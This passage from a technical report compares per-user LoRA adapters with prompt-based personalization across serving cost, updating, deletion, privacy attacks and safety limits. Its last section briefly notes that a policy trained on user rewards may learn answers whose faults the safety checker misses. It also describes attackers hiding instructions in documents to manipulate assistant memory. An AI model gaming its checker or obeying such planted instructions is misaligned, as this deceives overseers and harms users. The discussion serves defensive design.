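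## Serving cost, updating, deletion and safety

When prompts and per-user weights perform about equally well, a developer may choose between them based on what they cost to run and how easy they are to update, delete and check.

### Many adapters on one server

A server can add Ines's correction to the model's weights before it answers her. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but it serves only Ines, so a thousand users writing at once would need a thousand copies.

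Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, avoid the copies by computing the shared and personal parts of each layer separately. For an input $x$ from user $u$, the output is

$$Wx + B_u A_u x$$

The first term uses the same weights for every user, so the GPU computes it for a batch of users together. The second term uses different weights for each user, but at rank 8 it needs only about 0.4% as many multiplications as the first.

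S-LoRA keeps every adapter in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While that batch runs, it checks the queue and fetches the adapters for the next batch. One GPU could serve thousands of adapters this way. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) reports that fetching a rank-64 adapter of more than 100 MB takes 28 to 45 milliseconds, so fetching one of OPPU's 8.4 MB adapters should take only a few milliseconds. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that requests with adapters of different ranks slow one another down, which a provider can avoid by giving every user's adapter the same rank.

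Tests at the scale of a consumer assistant are rare. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems and found that the median main experiment used 20 adapters. Only ten systems reported any run with 1,000 or more. One platform lists a million adapter versions, but its serving tests kept only 64 ready for use. In one deployment that Kliukovkin cites, five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of requests, so keeping popular adapters on the GPU works well. Requests for personal adapters may be less concentrated, because each adapter has only one user.

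Adapters also interfere with prefix caching. Results cached under one adapter are generally invalid under another, because the adapter changes the cached values. If every prompt starts with 5,000 tokens of common instructions, a server running a shared model can process them once for everybody, but with per-user adapters it has to process them again for each user whose cache has expired. That can take more compute than processing the 3,500 tokens of retrieved comparisons that an adapter might replace.

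### When an adapter becomes cheaper

How soon an adapter saves more computation than its training used depends on what it replaces. The example here is a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and one unit is the computation for reading one token of a short text.

Training with DPO processes each of Ines's prompts twice, once with each response, which makes 750 tokens per comparison. Each token costs about three units: one for the forward pass, one for the backward pass and one for the reference model. Three passes over 200 comparisons therefore cost

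$$200 \times 750 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}350{,}000 \text{ units}$$

Reading the user's full history takes about 460,000 units of compute. Attention over such a long text adds about 2.3 units per token, which raises the total from 140,000. If the server has cached the history, it skips this step, but each new token still has to attend to the history, which takes about 4.6 units. For a 50-token question and a 150-token answer, that adds about 920 units.

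| What the adapter replaces | Units per request | Requests before the adapter is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, read every time | 460,000 | 3 |
| Full history, always cached | 460,000 once, then 920 | about 970 |
| Five retrieved comparisons | 3,500 | about 390 |
| Persona of 100 tokens | 100 | 13,500 |

If Ines writes ten times a day, the adapter recovers its training cost within a day compared with rereading the full history, in 39 days compared with retrieval, and in nearly four years compared with a persona. Each retraining adds that cost again, so if the developer retrains the adapter weekly, it never becomes cheaper than retrieval at this rate.

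These figures leave out shared training, the small amount of compute the adapter adds per token, and memory. The main drawback of caching is the memory it uses. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for a 20,000-token history at over 1 GB per user. At that rate, Ines's cache would take more than 7 GB, roughly a thousand times as much as her adapter. A developer who combines an adapter with a prompt, as in the best OPPU results, needs compute and memory for both.

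### Which commercial models customers can tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base model, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

Google still offers tuning, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash as a preview. Tuned models use up a customer's reserved capacity faster than untuned ones, which delays the break-even point. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the same form as Ines's comparisons. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*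 covers the LoRA training Google runs for open models such as Llama 3.1. The software company Tessl reports that customers can still tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. When a provider retires that model, the developer has to retrain every user's adapter, which requires having kept the users' histories. A written persona or a list of comparisons can be used with the new model unchanged.

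### New and reversed preferences

Suppose Ines takes on an apprentice and now wants full explanations that she can pass on. If she says so, a line added to her prompt takes effect with the next request, but her adapter keeps steering the model toward two-line answers until someone retrains it. If the retraining data contains her 200 old comparisons and 10 new ones, fewer than 5% of the examples reflect her new preference.

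The right update also depends on how a preference changes. *CAPTURE* (2026), a test of changing preferences, includes abrupt changes, gradual ones that emerge over three to five pieces of evidence, and recurring ones, in which a user switches back and forth. It also includes users who hold two preferences at once, each for a different area. If Ines wants explanations only for work that she shares with the apprentice, overwriting her old preference would be a mistake.

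Preference changes that the user never states are harder to handle. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users whose preferences change after life events. The user mentions the event but not the new preference, and the outdated preference is one of five answer options. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time with about 163,000 tokens of history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average, so most of the difficulty came from something other than the changes.

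In a smaller test of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations and scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Their accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points when a sentence stating the change was added. The questions were answerable, since most human annotators could infer the new preference for 86.7% of a sample of them. Retrieval lowered accuracy for all five models that Li and colleagues tested with it, because a conversation about a career change doesn't resemble a question about something like the style of an answer. An assistant might do better to ask Ines whether the apprentice changes what she wants.

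Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to learn how often life events change real preferences. After 17.5% of planned events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those moves may be ordinary inconsistency in how people rate their preferences.

People's writing changes over time. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divided the dated texts of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers into five periods. A person's texts from the first and last periods differed 1.9 to 7.1 times as much as random samples of that person's texts, depending on the measure. A new research topic would also count as a difference, so these results don't reflect only changes in taste.

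Retraining an adapter on new texts can erase old preferences that still hold. SPRInG therefore trains only on texts with a high score

$$S = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{adapter}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ and $p_{\text{adapter}}$ are the probabilities of the user's text without and with the current adapter, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours texts that the adapter predicts badly, and the second screens out gibberish. This selection improved results by 8.0% over training on everything. SPRInG also stores the texts that the updated adapter still predicts badly and retrieves them later, which added up to 23.2% over the adapter alone. The score can't distinguish a lasting change from an exception, such as a letter that Ines drafts in a client's voice.

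WASP avoids retraining by using a hypernetwork that keeps a fixed-size record of the user, updates it with each batch of new interactions and generates a new adapter. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the history is. At 20,000 tokens, retraining an OPPU adapter on the accumulated history took over 100 times as much. In a partly synthetic test on film genres, WASP was right about 100% of revised preferences and 99.7% of unchanged ones, compared with 32.9% and 89.8% for another recurrent method. Gains on real texts were much smaller. On product reviews, ROUGE-1 was 0.336 for WASP and 0.326 for the retrained adapters. On paper abstracts, a prompt with the full history beat WASP on two of four measures.

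### Reading and deleting what a system stores

If the assistant's memory of Ines contains the entry "prefers short answers with sources", she can read, correct or delete it. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that such memory is stored text, much like a conventional database, and so may fall under duties of access, correction and deletion. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate. California's law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so a wrong guess about Ines can be regulated just as her own statements are.

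Deleting the entry may not be enough. If a background process writes memories from past chats, it can make the same inference again unless the developer also removes the chats or records her objection.

Outsiders can study memory entries because they are readable. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using data that people had requested under the GDPR and donated. Of the 80 participants, 65 had entries.

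| Finding | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| No explicit request to remember | 96% |
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% |
| Special-category data, such as health | 7% |
| Psychological information, such as fears or goals | 52% |
| Directly grounded in what the user wrote | 84% |

OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet more than half the participants had special-category data in their memories. The exact percentages are less certain. Dash and colleagues identified requests to save information by looking for terms such as "remember" and "store", which could miss other wordings. GPT-4o labelled the personal data and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample. Sixty percent of participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. The entries also come from the tool that saves notes during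 a chat, so the figures may not describe ChatGPT's newer background summaries.

A memory entry grounded in what a user said can still be an inference. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Anyone who reads that entry can notice the assumption. If a LoRA adapter had absorbed the same assumption, the user could inspect only millions of numbers.

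Deleting a whole adapter is easy. In *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), each user's data affects only a folder of 2 to 5 MB. The developer deletes the folder, then checks that the model's output probabilities match those of the unpersonalized model. Deleting the folder removes the user's influence only if their data never entered the shared weights. If Ines was a seen user, the shared base, a hypernetwork or a bank of adapters may still reflect her comparisons after her own file is gone.

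Removing one fact is harder. *U-CAN* (2026) calls retraining on the remaining data the gold standard but notes that this is often impractical for each request. Retraining is more practical for one person's adapter, which took about 20 seconds to train in the Profile-to-PEFT experiments. But the developer must still have the remaining data and find every example that reveals the fact. If Ines wants the system to forget a client, the developer may have to find 30 comparisons that describe the client in different ways.

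Deleting a comparison is easier when each user has very few personal parameters. A developer using PReF can quickly refit a user's few weights without the deleted comparison. In the single-layer form of P-TTT, the adapted matrix is the shared matrix plus one term per comparison, so subtracting a comparison's term removes its effect exactly.

### What others can extract

An attacker with access to an adapter may learn something about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen attacks that try to tell whether a particular text was in that data. Even with cautious training settings, attacks could rank a text from the training data above one that wasn't in the data 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attacks revealed more when they compared the tuned model with its base model, which the attacker already has if the model is open.

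Such an attack confirms that a text the attacker already has was in the training data. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* tried to extract training text and found a lower risk with parameter-efficient methods than with standard fine-tuning, although some adapter designs unexpectedly memorized more. Weak differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, was enough to counter existing extraction attacks. An adapter trained repeatedly on one person's 200 comparisons might memorize more than models trained on larger datasets.

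A prompt exposes user data more directly than per-user training does, because the provider receives the retrieved history as plain text and the model can repeat it. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) argue that disguising the text doesn't solve the problem, because a profile that still supports personalization also lets the provider infer things about the user. The model can compute on encrypted text instead, but this often makes it more than a thousand times slower.

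In their alternative, the provider's large model receives only the question and proposes a few tokens at a time. A small model on the user's device reads the private history and replaces tokens that don't suit the user. This kept 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality achieved by sending the history to the large model, and leaked only 1.5% to 3.5% more than the question alone. The small model wrote about 9% of the tokens. The provider still sees the corrected text, so some information about the user leaks.

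### Limits that apply to everyone

Ines can reasonably choose the length, format and tone of her answers. Her preferences shouldn't affect whether the assistant calls a deduction legal, reveals another client's data or helps with fraud. Those limits keep answers accurate and protect other people, so they should be the same for every user.

Training on personal preferences can weaken them. Separate training on users with opposed tastes lowered a reward model's safety score by 10 points in the study by Dong and colleagues. One safeguard is to apply common limits before personal taste. When the assistant re-ranks its drafts, it chooses

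$$y^* = \arg\max_{y:\; s(x,y)\, \ge\, \tau} r(x,y \mid H_u)$$

where $s$ is a common score for safety or accuracy and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable value. Only $r$ depends on Ines, so however much she would like a draft, it can't win if it fails the common check. This works with either approach, but it depends on the checker. If the developer also trains a policy on her rewards, that policy may learn to write answers whose faults the checker misses.

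With in-context personalization, the provider can train the limits into one model and fix a fault for everyone with one update. But user information still changes the model's answers, so the provider should extend the earlier flattery test to many varied histories and to refusals. That test compares answers with and without a profile.

Some of those test histories should contain hostile text. Loomba and Leong warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what a memory system stores, for instance through an instruction hidden in a document. *CAPTURE* counts only what the user wrote, not the assistant's replies, as evidence of a preference. That rule wouldn't exclude an instruction that Ines unknowingly pastes from a client's email.

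With adapters, every user has a slightly different model, so one adapter's good result is only weak evidence that another will do well, but the provider can test them all. A thousand test requests of 200 tokens each, including the answers, take about 200,000 units of computation, or 15% of the training computation in the earlier example, although generating answers takes longer than this count suggests. If an adapter passes every test, the provider can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. The provider has to repeat the tests each time it retrains the adapter.

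Testing a sample takes less work but can miss faults that affect individual users. If 3,000 randomly chosen adapters out of a million all pass, up to about 0.1% of the rest, or 1,000 people's adapters, could still be faulty. Testing a shared model on a sample of user histories has the same limit. A provider could screen every adapter by comparing its output probabilities with the shared model's on questions that should get the same answer for everyone, then fully test the adapters that differ most.

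Some providers appear to test tuned models automatically. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum is about a fine-tuning job that failed during a "moderation eval" for refusals. Serving software offers little protection against untrusted adapters. None of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin reviewed deals with admitting them, so a provider that lets users upload adapters needs a separate check before the server loads them.

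Because the server computes the personal term $B_u A_u x$ separately, it can leave that term out when a classifier recognizes a request about weapons or self-harm, and answer with the shared model alone. But when the provider updates the shared model to correct a fault, every existing adapter modifies weights that it wasn't trained with, so the provider has to retest or retrain them all.
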